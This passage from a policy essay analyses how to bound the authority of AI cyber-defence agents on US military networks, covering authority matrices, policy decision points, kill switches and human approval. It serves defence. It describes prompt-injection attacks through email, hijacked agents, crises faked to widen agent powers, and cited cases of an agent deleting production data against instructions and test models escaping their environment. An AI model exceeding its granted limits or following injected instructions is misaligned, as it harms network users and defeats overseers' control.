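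Cyber Command holds this authority and exercises it through the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command (DCDC). DCDC was called JFHQ-DODIN until May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth renamed it and made it a subordinate unified command (Mavica, 2026, *JFHQ-DODIN elevated to subordinate unified command; renamed DoD Cyber Defense Command*). Its commander also runs the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), according to DefenseScoop. DCDC directs internal defence across 45 areas, which cover the combatant commands, the armed services and the defence agencies.

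Army Cyber Command holds directive authority delegated by the Secretary of Defense and Cyber Command, and has delegated it to NETCOM, whose regional cyber centres run the network. An order to block an address might therefore pass through Cyber Command, DCDC, Army Cyber Command, NETCOM and a regional centre before anyone in the depot's operations centre changed a firewall. Army authorizing officials must comply with such orders, so an official who has accepted the risk of leaving a server running may still have to switch it off.

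A standing grant of authority lets the operations centre act before an order arrives, but a later order overrides the grant. Someone needs to be responsible for updating the agent's limits whenever an order changes what the centre may do, or the agent will keep following an outdated matrix.

### Civilian agencies

Civilian agencies have no equivalent of Cyber Command. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information in proportion to the risk. The agency head delegates the work to a chief information officer, who designates a senior information security officer, usually called the chief information security officer, to run the security programme. That officer would normally draft the matrix and oversee the operations centre. As in the Army, an authorizing official still decides whether to accept the risk that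 an agent might take down a benefits payment system.

CISA can use binding operational directives and, for urgent threats, emergency directives to order civilian agencies to act. In December 2020, after attackers had compromised SolarWinds Orion, a network management product, CISA's Emergency Directive 21-01 required affected agencies to disconnect the product or power it down immediately. The agencies' own staff had to do this. A similar directive today would require an agency to act but would not authorize its software to do so, so an agency official would have to grant that authority. CISA's directives do not apply to national security systems or to certain systems that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies operate.

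### What an official cannot pass on

Nobody can delegate to software more authority than they hold. In July 2025, for example, the U.S. Army's *Authorizing Officials for Operational and Tactical Enclaves* made corps commanders authorizing officials for the networks their forces take into the field. These commanders may not accept risk beyond their own network's firewall or delegate authorisation decisions. A corps commander therefore can't let an agent change settings on a neighbouring network, even if both networks carry the same supply data and the agent has a working password for each.

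A standing grant is compatible with the ban on delegation only if the corps commander has already made the decision about risk. The commander may appoint a trained representative to handle daily business, but that person has no authority to make decisions about risk, and software can hardly have more authority than a human deputy. By signing a row that allows five workstation isolations per incident, the commander accepts in advance the harm that five mistaken isolations could do. The agent then decides only whether a particular workstation fits the row.

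If a row in the matrix is as vague as "take necessary steps to contain the intrusion", the agent has to decide how much disruption is acceptable, a decision the commander was not allowed to delegate. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, similarly said in August 2026 that humans were responsible for all risk and that no agent could yet "assume risk on their own behalf" (DefenseScoop, *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*).

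### Protection conditions

The US military already changes its network defences as the threat changes. Cyber Command uses five settings, called Cyberspace Protection Conditions (CPCON), to control how tightly networks are restricted. They range from level 5, where all network functions are available, to level 1, where operators preserve critical services and block or disable the rest. An older Department of Defense scheme, INFOCON, also had five levels, from "normal" through alpha, bravo and charlie to delta, which meant a general attack.

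In practice the levels work unevenly. *Towards Centralized Orchestration of Cyber Protection Condition (CPCON)* (Timmons, Lukaszewski and colleagues, 2025) describes how Navy operators carry out each change of level by hand, differently on different equipment, and then report their own compliance. The team, based largely at the Naval Postgraduate School, built a prototype to automate the changes and tested it on a small simulated network running on three laptops.

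In the test, one machine flooded a server with requests. The software slowed that machine and recommended a higher protection level. After a person raised the level from 4 to 3, the software blocked web traffic to and from the non-essential part of the network, started watching servers for particular behaviour, and prepared a tool that could isolate any machine. When a web server tried to make a suspicious outbound connection, the software isolated it at once and recommended level 2. It waited for approval before cutting off the non-essential machines.

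A person chose the level throughout, but choosing level 3 also set up a later automatic action. The software took the web server offline without asking, even though the server was in a part of the network that the researchers had labelled essential and the software needed permission to disconnect less important machines. An operator who raises the level should know which automatic actions come with it. The researchers used one scripted series of attacks to test whether the software could carry out directives and confirm the result, so their results don't show how often it would isolate a server that had not been compromised.

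CPCON also differs from an authority matrix in that a higher alert takes services away from the network's users but does not in itself give software more freedom to act. The Army began to consider giving software that freedom in the spring of 2026.

### A wargame set in 2027

On 27 April 2026, the Army brought senior executives from 14 technology companies to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise called AI Table Top Exercise 2.0. The office of Brandon Pugh, principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, hosted it, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organisation, helped design it, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* lists 12 of the companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The other two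 asked not to be named.

The scenario was set in 2027, after a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had turned into a cyber war against US military networks. The enemy used AI to launch repeated waves of attacks that adapted to the Army's defences. According to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, each executive suggested how to respond, and officers and officials asked questions. The organisers did not simulate the fighting move by move.

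Pugh told reporters afterwards that the Army might accept a different level of risk under heavy attack than in peacetime, and asked whether the degree of human involvement should change too. Eubank left with 19 points to work on, none of which was a product. The biggest was that the Army had to decide how much risk to accept from agents, and Eubank told the staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum". A person would approve most actions in peacetime, and agents would take more of them alone as conditions moved closer to war.

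The exercise is weak evidence that the Army needs such a continuum. It assumed that the attacks moved arguably faster than human defenders could follow, so it could not test whether a real enemy would be that fast. Several of the companies also sell automated defence. The exercise was more useful for exposing a gap in policy, since the officials present had no agreed answer to Pugh's question.

The Army does not appear to have published a written policy on the continuum by early December 2026. In describing Project Griffin, one of the efforts that grew out of the exercise, Pugh has since told AFCEA, a defence communications association, that policy and legal questions remain about letting agents respond on their own. In October, Eubank said that a human was still in the loop for all agents' work. Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that a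 governance board inside the command decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. For now, the continuum seems to consist of that board's decisions, with no public document for commanders elsewhere in the Army to copy.

### How Task Force Lexington widens the limits

Army Cyber Command is assessing agents from Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people that the command set up in April 2026. By August the command had 17 teams of agents, which it calls agentic mission elements, searching the Defense Department's network for threats every day.

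The task force treats an agent much like a new recruit. In AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, Eubank explained that each agent gets a work role, such as host analyst or data engineer, and a job qualification record. It trains to the standard the command sets for people, then works on a mission while a person watches. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, adds that agents operate in a sandbox, a closed test environment, before they move onto the Army's network. People check the work and retrain an agent that makes a mistake. The command gradually loosens an agent's limits as it improves, and leaders meet daily to set those limits.

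Widening an agent's authority this way is sensible because each step follows some evidence about its work. But the comparison with a recruit has weaknesses. A soldier who learns from one mistake rarely forgets how to do the rest of the job, whereas retraining a model can change its behaviour on other tasks, so the earlier record may no longer describe the agent now on the network. Identical copies of an agent can also make the same mistake in many places at once.

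Eubank said in October that none of the command's agents had strayed, but did not say how many actions they had taken, which affects how much their record shows about their reliability. If an agent had isolated 300 machines without a mistake, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 per cent, since an agent with that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes. After only 30 isolations without a mistake, the rate could plausibly be nearly 10 per cent. These figures assume that future cases will resemble past ones, and a wartime enemy would try to make them different.

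"Human in the loop" may cover more than one arrangement here. In August, Eubank described people as both in and on the loop, and Ceder reports that each team of agents checked in daily with a human team. A daily check-in differs from approving each action beforehand. If an agent could isolate a machine at 09:00 and report it at 17:00, that level should be labelled conditional or independent in the matrix, regardless of how briefings describe it.

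Brian Hermann, a DISA official, estimated that automation could take on 75 to 80 per cent of a defensive operator's daily work. He was talking about routine work, and told MeriTalk that the agency would still need at least as many people as it has now for what he called the "higher-end fight". A centre could reach 80 per cent by having agents read logs and sort alerts while people approved every isolation, so the estimate gives little guidance on how much authority to delegate.

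### Whether wartime justifies looser limits

Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) describes the command's first AI officer, Novotny, as embracing a level of risk that comes with military missions. The case for looser wartime limits can be made without relying on this willingness to take risks, because a conflict changes the figures used to set each threshold.

The agent may act without review when the probability of a real attack exceeds F/(F + H), where F is the harm from a mistaken action and H is the harm from waiting. Suppose a war makes attacks ten times as common on the logistics network, so that 1 event in 100 is part of an attack. The same detector's alerts would then be right 50 per cent of the time, up from 9 per cent. Suppose also that analysts are so busy that an alert waits four hours, which raises H from 50 lost hours to 200. The threshold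 for disabling the clerk's account would fall from 17 to about 5 per cent, well below the 50 per cent probability that the alert is right. An official with these figures should let the agent disable the account without review, even if the official's tolerance for risk has not changed.

Errors do the most harm in wartime, which is the main objection, but an intruder also does more damage then. If the war multiplies both F and H by ten, the threshold doesn't change. The objection is strongest for systems the fighting depends on. With H at 200, the threshold for shutting down the login server is 67 per cent, still above the alert's 50 per cent. On the night before the convoys leave, the shutdown might lose 4,000 hours instead of 400, and the threshold would be 95 per cent. War strengthens the case for automatic action on the clerk's account but weakens it for the server, so it would be a mistake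 to loosen every row with a single switch.

False alarms would continue in wartime, so isolations would still need a cap. Looser limits also give more power to anyone who hijacks the agent. In *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026), an Army official warned that vulnerable agents would leave the Army exposed if adversaries attacked them. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, calling it "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats, though the Army programme in question is mainly offensive.

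A commander can sometimes get faster decisions by moving the human approver instead of giving the agent more authority. That was part of the reasoning behind the July 2025 change, which gave authorisation decisions to corps commanders, who keep them during exercises, operations and joint operations. But joint task forces in the Pacific, where the 2027 wargame took place, still have no authorizing officials of their own. Appointing some, and putting an approver on duty at the depot, would shorten the wait for approval. It would also help if jamming cut the depot off from headquarters, the situation in which the fictional Blue-17 acted alone because nobody answered.

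### Faking a crisis

An enemy who knows that agents get more freedom in a crisis has a reason to fake one. Suppose an agent's limits loosen automatically when the number of alerts rises sharply. An intruder plants signs of infection on harmless machines, producing 900 extra alerts a day. The total rises from about 110 to about 1,010, of which ten are still real, so the chance that any given alert is real drops from 9 to 1 per cent. The real war in the earlier example would produce only about 200 alerts a day, half of them correct. Because the fake crisis produces about five times as many alerts as the war, the agent would get its widest powers when its alerts were least reliable.

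The share of recent alerts that proved real is a better guide, because planted alerts push it down. But it takes time to measure, and someone has to review the alerts during an attack. So a person with evidence from outside the network, such as intelligence reports or fighting elsewhere, should decide when to change the setting. CPCON is a precedent, because people set its levels and the Navy prototype could only recommend a change. Whoever loosens the setting must also hold the authority that the looser setting would grant. For example, a corps commander could loosen limits inside the corps network but not beyond its firewall.

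An enemy can deceive people too, so switching to the looser setting by mistake should be safe. That means deciding in advance which rows it changes, excluding actions the agent cannot undo, and having the setting lapse after a day or so unless someone renews it. For the depot, the two settings might look like this.

| Response | Ordinary setting | Declared conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Block an address | Alone, if no machine has used it in the past month | Alone, if no essential system has used it in the past month |
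| Isolate a workstation | Alone, up to five per incident | Alone, up to twenty per incident, except machines the mission owner has listed |
| Disable a user's account | Duty analyst approves | Alone, except accounts the mission owner has listed |
| Shut down the login server | Incident response lead approves | Same rule, with an approver on duty at the depot |
| Read a user's mailbox | No grant until the legal authority is clear | No change |
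| Disable the foreign server | No grant | No change |

The cap of twenty is a guess, and the mission owner should help set it, since the depot may need more than half its workstations to load a convoy. The last two rows stay the same because declaring a conflict on the logistics network changes the agent's settings but not the law, and because authority for operations abroad comes from a different source.

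## Enforcing the limits in software

An authority matrix can stop an agent from shutting down the login server only if software checks each action against the matrix before the action takes effect. Security engineers call this software a policy decision point. It can allow an action, refuse it or hold it for a person to review. An enforcement point, such as the firewall or the endpoint manager, carries out the allowed actions.

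### From alert to ticket

At 02:40 the depot's agent reads the alert, looks up the foreign server and concludes that the workstation should be disconnected from the network. The agent can't do this itself, so it sends the decision point a request with its identity, the action, the target, and the alert and incident numbers.

The decision point finds the row for isolating workstations and confirms that this agent holds the grant, that the inventory lists the target as a workstation, and that the agent has isolated fewer than five machines in this incident. It also checks that the alert's 9 per cent probability is above the row's 4 per cent threshold. Every condition is met, so it sends the endpoint manager a signed approval that covers only this machine and expires within a minute. The endpoint manager isolates the machine and reports back, a ticket records each step, and the on-call lead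 gets a page.

Other requests that night would end differently.

| Request from the agent | What the decision point finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a sixth workstation | The agent has used up its five | The request waits for the incident response lead |
| Disable the clerk's account | The row requires approval | The request waits for the duty analyst |
| Block the login server's address at the firewall | Other machines have used the address in the past month | Refused |
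| Read the clerk's mailbox | No grant | Refused |

The firewall request shows why a row needs conditions about effects as well as a list of commands. Blocking the login server's address would cut off its users as surely as shutting the server down, but a row meant for minor changes would allow the block if it listed only commands.

If ten copies of the agent each keep their own count, the cap of five isolations per incident allows fifty. The decision point therefore has to keep one count for all of them, including isolations it has approved but the endpoint manager has not yet carried out. An agent that can open incidents can also give itself more isolations, because each new incident allows another five. Either a person should open incidents or the row needs a daily cap too.

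A held request can also go out of date. If the analyst doesn't approve it until 03:20, the network may have given the workstation's address to a different machine by then, so the decision point should run its checks again after the approval. Checking only when the agent starts up is worse. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), describes an invented customer support agent that received broad access at start-up and relied on saved approvals afterwards. An attacker who took over a scheduling component could use the agent to reach account functions that should have needed a fresh check each time. The agencies recommend that a central decision point verify identity and authority for every request. This also helps put orders from superiors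 into effect, because a limit changed once in the matrix applies to the agent's next request.

### Why the check sits outside the agent

Writing the limits into the agent's instructions would be simpler but unreliable, because agents sometimes disregard their instructions. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's briefing, mentions a technology company whose agent deleted production data while trying to fix a problem, even though its instructions explicitly told it not to guess and not to run destructive or irreversible commands. A language model processes its instructions as text along with all its other input, and nothing guarantees that it will follow them over the rest. A decision point can be ordinary code that gives the same answer every time to the same request in the same circumstances. An official can test it by sending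 it a thousand requests that it should refuse.

The check works only if the agent can't bypass it. An agent that holds the firewall's administrator password can send commands straight to the firewall. So the agent should hold only a credential for the decision point, and the enforcement points should reject any command without the decision point's approval. The depot agent's old mail credential opens every mailbox, so the agent could use it to get around the matrix's mailbox row, however carefully that row was written.

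A capable agent may also break through a barrier. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an OpenAI test in which models exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted to leave their test environment. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, looking for the solution to the test. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the episode shows what the models could do, not how they usually behave. Still, a decision point is software too and needs at least as much protection as the login server. The directorate recommended several overlapping controls for this reason.

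An outside check can look up the target and count earlier isolations, but it can't verify the agent's own estimate of the probability that the attack is real. A hijacked agent could attach 99 per cent to any request. The decision point should instead use the alert number to get that figure from the detector, and the agent should have no way to edit it. The check also can't determine whether an action within the limits is sensible, so if the agent picks the wrong five workstations, all five requests pass.

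Earlier designs differed in where decisions were made. In the 2010s the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory worked on Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense (IACD), which connected products from different vendors through an orchestrator and treated sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting as separate functions. A NATO research group designed the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defence Agent (AICA) for military equipment that might lose contact with headquarters, so the agent itself sensed, planned, acted and learned, much like the fictional Blue-17. *IRSDA* (2025), a paper on automated intrusion response, counts AICA among the recent designs built on cooperating agents. Because IACD separates deciding from acting, it is easier to put a check between them. AICA keeps working when the link to headquarters fails, whereas a system that relies on a central decision point may not.

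### Zero trust and automated response

Decision points and enforcement points are central to zero trust, a security approach that checks every request because attackers may already be inside the network. NSA's *Automation and Orchestration Pillar*, guidance for Defense Department organisations, describes a scenario in which someone tries to open a protected resource from a device the organisation doesn't manage. The enforcement point sends the request to the decision point, which denies it. Later, in a simulated attack, the decision point detects an anomaly in a user's access pattern and signals the enforcement point to end the connection.

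The NSA recommends that an organisation gather its written security policies into one inventory and check them for gaps and conflicts before automating any of this. It then recommends access profiles for people and for "non-person entities", a category that would include agents, with conditions such as time, place and frequency. It also recommends stricter rules for mission-critical resources and refusing anything the rules don't explicitly allow. The guidance isn't mandatory, but it supplies much of what a decision point needs. A rule that distinguishes workstations from servers also depends on an accurate device inventory. If the inventory lists the login server as a workstation, the agent can isolate it without human approval and every check will pass.

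The NSA's scheme mainly controls access, such as whether a laptop may open a file, so refusing a request is usually safe. With an authority matrix, refusing an agent's request to disconnect a laptop may leave an intruder connected. For the depot workstation, waiting for a review does more harm on average than isolating the machine at once. Refusal is still the right default for actions missing from the matrix, because no official has accepted their risk. But a refused request should reach a person quickly, since the suspected intruder may be real.

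Ending a connection also needs its own row in the matrix. In the NSA's scenario it looks like an access decision, but for a supply officer cut off halfway through loading a convoy, it has the same effect as a disabled account. The scenario also has the system automatically adapt its policies to emerging threats, which is reasonable for rules that tighten access. But if the same mechanism could widen an agent's authority, an enemy could trigger it by faking a crisis, so the matrix should not adapt automatically.

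### Project Griffin

The US Army is now trying to buy a system of this kind. After the April 2026 wargame, Brandon Pugh's office identified about 20 possible capabilities and narrowed them to three projects, according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. One would let Panoptic Junction, an existing threat-detection tool, take action. Another would use agents to assess the security of the Army's network and its vendors. The third, Project Griffin, is to produce the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON) to respond to attacks on the Army's part of the military network.

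Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* reproduces the Army's notice to companies. IRON must take in alerts from many sources, separate real threats from false positives, and act through existing security tools, for example by isolating a computer or blocking traffic. It must also create and update a service ticket for every action. Lawrence adds further requirements from the solicitation:

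- Administrators in the Army and the Pentagon can set, adjust and audit the confidence thresholds that determine the level of response.
- A "master kill switch" stops pending autonomous actions at the higher tiers within seconds.
- An "undo" function reverses the commands that the agents have sent to enforcement points, such as Microsoft Defender or the endpoint manager Tychon.

IRON's commands currently cover seven functions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching. Neither account lists the other five or defines the tiers, but the two named functions belong in different rows of an authority matrix. A temporary block ends by itself, while a patch can break software that relied on the old version. A patch that forces a restart also clears the machine's memory, which makes it a delete by Lenny Zeltser's test, like shutting down the login server.

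The notice does not specify whether the check would run outside the agent. It calls IRON a "decision-making context filter" that will analyse the context, enforce policies and trigger the response. A vendor could meet that description with a language model that judges the alert and separate code that checks the matrix, or with a model that does the whole job. An authorizing official should find out which design the vendor used before accepting the risk.

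The ticket requirement raises a similar problem if the agent writes the ticket, because the record is then the agent's own account of what happened. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The decision point and the enforcement point should each write their own entries in the ticket, and the agent's explanation can appear as a comment under the agent's name.

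Adjustable thresholds are useful, but changing one can change the risk that an official has accepted. The depot's threshold for disabling an account is 17 per cent. If an administrator lowered it to 5 per cent and the system acted without approval, all of the day's roughly 110 alerts would qualify, since each has a 9 per cent chance of being a real attack. Wrongly disabling about 100 accounts would lose 1,000 hours of work, while acting on the ten real attacks would save 500. An audit would reveal the change only afterwards, so it would be better for the software to reject a new threshold until the authorizing official has signed it.

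Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, also told companies to keep down the cost of tokens, the units of text by which AI providers charge. This is partly a security matter. The Five Eyes agencies warn of "sponge attacks", which use up a system's computing capacity. An agent that needs two minutes per alert can handle 720 a day, so an attacker who raised the daily number of alerts from 110 to 1,010 would put it further behind every hour and increase the Army's bill.

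In October 2026 the Army announced that it had chosen Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology (WWT), a technology services company, from more than 100 submissions. The pilot is worth $2.6 million in total, according to *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026). WWT is working with Crogl to connect agents with the tools and data that cyber teams use. A WWT vice president called the work a prototype and said it resembled work for the Air Force. The award is recent, and Harper reports no results yet. Pugh has said that the agents will respond together with a human operator at first and perhaps alone later, so early results may be better evidence of how well the agents propose actions than of how safely they act alone.

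### How far the Five Eyes guidance allows this

The Five Eyes guidance, read literally, would rule out much of Project Griffin. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to critical systems. Changing firewall settings on a military network is a sensitive task. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, is one of the guidance's six authors.

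The guidance makes more sense for defenders if "low-risk" describes a row of the matrix and not the whole network. Isolating one depot workstation is low-risk even though the network carries military supplies. Other advice supports this reading. The agencies want human approval before actions where a mistake would be serious, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, and that approval would be unnecessary if agents were never used for such actions. In its July statement, the Australian Signals Directorate wrote that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, provided organisations start with lower-risk uses and widen the agents' autonomy as confidence grows. Even on this reading, patching a server that the whole network depends on would be hard to class as low-risk.

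The agencies insist that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. An agent that classified its own actions could avoid approval by labeling a server shutdown as routine maintenance. But "designers or operators" is too broad for the Army, because it could include an engineer at Amazon, and only a government official can accept risk on the Army's behalf. The authorizing official should therefore approve the list of actions that need human approval.

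### Stopping an agent

IRON's kill switch stops pending actions but cannot undo completed ones. If an agent isolates a machine every two seconds, a person takes 30 seconds to notice, and the switch takes another five to work, the agent will have isolated 17 machines. A cap of five would have stopped it after ten seconds, limiting the damage in the first half-minute. The switch is useful mainly for actions that the system deliberately delays.

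A short delay before the agent acts can reduce the total harm. In the declared-conflict setting, the depot's agent may disable an account on its own, and half of its alerts are right. A real intruder does 50 hours of harm for each hour of waiting, so a one-minute delay loses about 0.4 hours per alert on average. Wrongly disabling an account loses 10 hours, and half the alerts are wrong, so a watcher who caught every mistake within the minute would save an average of 5 hours per alert. The delay is therefore worthwhile if the watcher catches more than about one mistake in twelve. This calculation leaves out real attacks that the watcher lets through by stopping the agent.

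The switch should act on the decision point and the queue of approved commands. Shutting down the agent's own program may leave commands waiting at the firewall, which will still carry them out. The switch should leave finished isolations in place, because otherwise an intruder would have good reason to get someone to press it. Anyone on duty could safely be allowed to use the switch, since it only takes authority away from the agent. Only someone who could have granted that authority should be able to switch the agent back on.

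### What undo leaves behind

An undo command restores a setting, but it may not reverse the effects of having changed it. If the agent wrongly isolates the clerk's workstation at 02:41 and an analyst undoes it at 08:00, a supply request due at 03:00 still arrives five hours late. If the agent patched the machine and restarted it, removing the patch won't bring back the clerk's unsaved work or the traces of an intruder in its memory. IRON's undo requirement is therefore a poor reason to raise a row's autonomy level unless someone has checked which effects the undo would not reverse.

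Undoing an action can also cause harm. If the agent blocks an address at 02:41 and an analyst blocks a second one at 02:55, restoring the firewall to its 02:40 state removes both blocks. A better undo removes only the agent's rule, so the ticket must record the exact change the agent made.

When the alert was right, undoing the response lets the attacker back in. An intruder who hijacked the depot's agent could ask it to reconnect every isolated machine, and each reconnection would look like an ordinary correction. The matrix should therefore give reversals their own row. The agent could prepare a reconnection and the duty analyst could approve it. The temporary address block needs no such approval because it ends automatically after a day.

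### One identity for each job

Giving an agent a separate identity for each job limits what an attacker can make it do. The depot's agent might use one account both to remove phishing emails and to isolate workstations. An attacker could then send an email containing a hidden instruction to isolate the transport office's computers. If the agent follows the instruction, the decision point allows the action because the account holds a grant to isolate workstations. If the agent handles email under a separate identity without that grant, the decision point refuses.

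Shared identities also make audit logs misleading. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. Because everything happens under the agent's trusted name, the logs look normal and nobody notices for some time. If the organisation does notice, it has to stop all of the agent's work, since all of it runs on one account.

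The agencies recommend that each agent have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and that a registry list every agent and the roles it may perform. Systems should reject any agent or key missing from the registry, and someone should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. Credentials should expire when the job is complete. The credential issued to the depot's agent for the isolation, which was completed at 02:41, would then be useless to anyone who stole it at 02:45.

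These measures work better against stolen credentials than against a hijacked agent, which can request a new credential under its own name. The agencies also recommend attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running unmodified code. Attestation would reveal that an intruder had replaced the agent's program, but not that an email had been used to manipulate the agent, because the agent's code would be unchanged.

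### Borrowed permissions

Agents increasingly work in teams. Lawrence reports that the Army's Task Force Lexington has "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, with network analysts among the roles. Cyber Protection Teams are military units that hunt for intruders and defend networks. In a team like that, an agent that is only allowed to read logs can get around that limit by asking another agent to act.

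Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The Five Eyes guidance has an example close to IRON's patching function. In it, an agent that installs security patches has broad rights to change files. An insider asks it to apply a patch on all machines and clean up the firewall logs. The insider isn't in the privileged IT group and could not have deleted the logs directly, but the agent deletes them because its own permissions allow it.

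One fix is to allow a request only if everyone in the chain has the right to take the requested action. If the insider asks the patching agent to delete logs, the decision point checks both the insider's rights and the agent's, and refuses because the insider has no right to delete logs. Applied strictly, though, this rule would stop agents from acting on findings from agents with different rights. A log-reading agent could never trigger an isolation, however strong its evidence, because it has no right to isolate anything.

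The decision point needs to distinguish instructions from evidence. When the log-reading agent reports a suspicious machine, the containment agent should look up the alert itself and make a request under its own grant. If no such alert exists, the request fails. When one agent does pass its authority to another, the guidance recommends that the delegation expire and that a record show the whole chain of grants. It also recommends that no agent be able to change its own privileges.

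### Instructions hidden in data

Hidden instructions are probably the hardest of these problems because a language model cannot reliably distinguish data from commands. CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* notes that some companies admit the problem may never be solved. Filters catch some attacks, but whoever writes the matrix has to assume that others will succeed.

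The most promising defence in the Five Eyes guidance is to split the work between agents with separate roles, such as a "Reader" and an "Actuator". In the depot, the Reader would open the clerk's files and any messages the intruder left but could not change anything, while the Actuator could request isolations but would never see the files. This separation partly resolves the conflict in the FBI's advice between automatic containment and human validation.

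The split fails if the Reader can send the Actuator free text, because a hidden instruction can survive in a summary. The handover should consist of fixed fields, such as a machine's inventory number and an alert number. A hijacked Reader could still name uncompromised machines, but the decision point would refuse any without an alert, and the cap would limit the rest to five.

The agencies also suggest requiring several agents to agree before an action with moderate stakes, and a person to approve it as well when the stakes are high. Agreement helps only when the agents make different mistakes. If an attack works on each of three agents one time in ten, independently, it works on all three one time in a thousand. Three copies of the same model reading the same email are far from independent, so the attack could still work on all three nearly one time in ten. The second check should come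 from a different model that looks at different evidence, or from a simple rule.

### When the decision point is out of reach

Central checking creates a single point of failure. If an enemy jams the depot's link to headquarters or crashes the decision point, the enforcement points stop receiving approvals and the agent cannot act. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that an agent stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. That default is safe in an office, but in a depot under attack it lets the enemy easily switch off the automated defence.

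The depot could keep a local decision point with a signed copy of the matrix that expires after a day. The local decision point would not receive information about isolations elsewhere, so ten cut-off depots, each with a cap of five, could isolate fifty machines in total. Headquarters would have to set a smaller cap for each depot in advance, such as two, which would limit the total to twenty. New orders and the central kill switch would not reach the depot either, so the local copy should allow only actions that someone on site can stop and reverse. The agent could then still isolate the clerk's workstation during the jamming, but a request to shut down the login server would wait for whoever was on duty at the depot.

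## How well human approval works as a check

The depot's matrix leaves the hardest decisions to people, which protects the network only if they refuse bad requests. Burak Oktenli, who researches authority over autonomous systems, objected to relying on human approval in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. He argued that an agent may finish an action before anyone can intervene, and that several steps may add up to serious harm even if each looks harmless.

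### Actions that finish too soon

Oktenli argues that if a system finishes an action before its supervisor can step in, the action was in practice taken without authority. The commander answers for the result but never made the decision. The article describes battlefield agents that make "hundreds of microdecisions a minute".

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a minute. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, timed people without a software background as they approved or refused 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. They took an average of 142 seconds for all 18, or about 8 seconds each. At that pace, reviewing every action the agent takes would require 27 people working without a pause. Security decisions take longer. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, found that security analysts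 needed about 57 minutes to judge 25 suspicious emails, or 2.3 minutes each. At that pace, reviewing the agent's actions would require about 460 analysts.

The depot's agent is far slower, and the workload depends on what people have to approve. Making one decision on each of the day's 110 alerts would take an analyst about four hours. If the agent took 20 steps per alert and needed approval for each step, the reviews would take 84 hours a day, which would fill more than ten eight-hour shifts. At 8 seconds a step, one analyst could finish in five hours, but Yan's participants, working at that speed, let through 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the task required.

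*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a paper on recent security incidents involving agents, proposes testing arrangements like these by comparing the shortest time in which an action could do harm with the time needed to raise an alert and stop the action, under a realistic workload. By this test, the page to the on-call lead cannot prevent a mistaken isolation, because the endpoint manager cuts off the workstation within seconds, before the lead can wake up, read the page and log in. The page is still useful because the lead can reconnect the machine, but the matrix shouldn't count it as a barrier.

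Oktenli's conclusion about authority goes too far for this row, though, because the commander who signed it decided in advance to accept up to five mistaken isolations per incident. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, calls such a set of limits an "action envelope" and restricts it to actions that the organisation can reverse soon enough. Oktenli's objection is much stronger when a matrix relies on a watcher to stop an irreversible action, such as killing a process that holds the only evidence of an intrusion.

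Oktenli proposes that the system hold any high-stakes action for a fixed time and abort it unless someone authorises it. Aborting by default is sensible for the login server and for the armed drone in the article's example, but it is the wrong default for the workstation, where waiting does more harm on average than acting.

### Harmless steps that add up

Accumulated harm is harder to prevent because even an attentive reviewer can miss it. Suppose the agent, under the declared-conflict setting, isolates four workstations and disables two accounts within an hour, and every action is within its limits. But the workstations are the only ones that can print loading orders, the accounts belong to the two supervisors who can issue orders on paper, and the mission owner listed none of them as essential. The convoy can't leave, even though an approver who saw the requests one at a time could reasonably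 have approved all six.

Small risks also accumulate without any such pattern. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1 per cent chance of interrupting something important, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. Someone therefore has to assess the total effect, which is hard to do while reviewing individual steps.

### What analysts miss when software advises them

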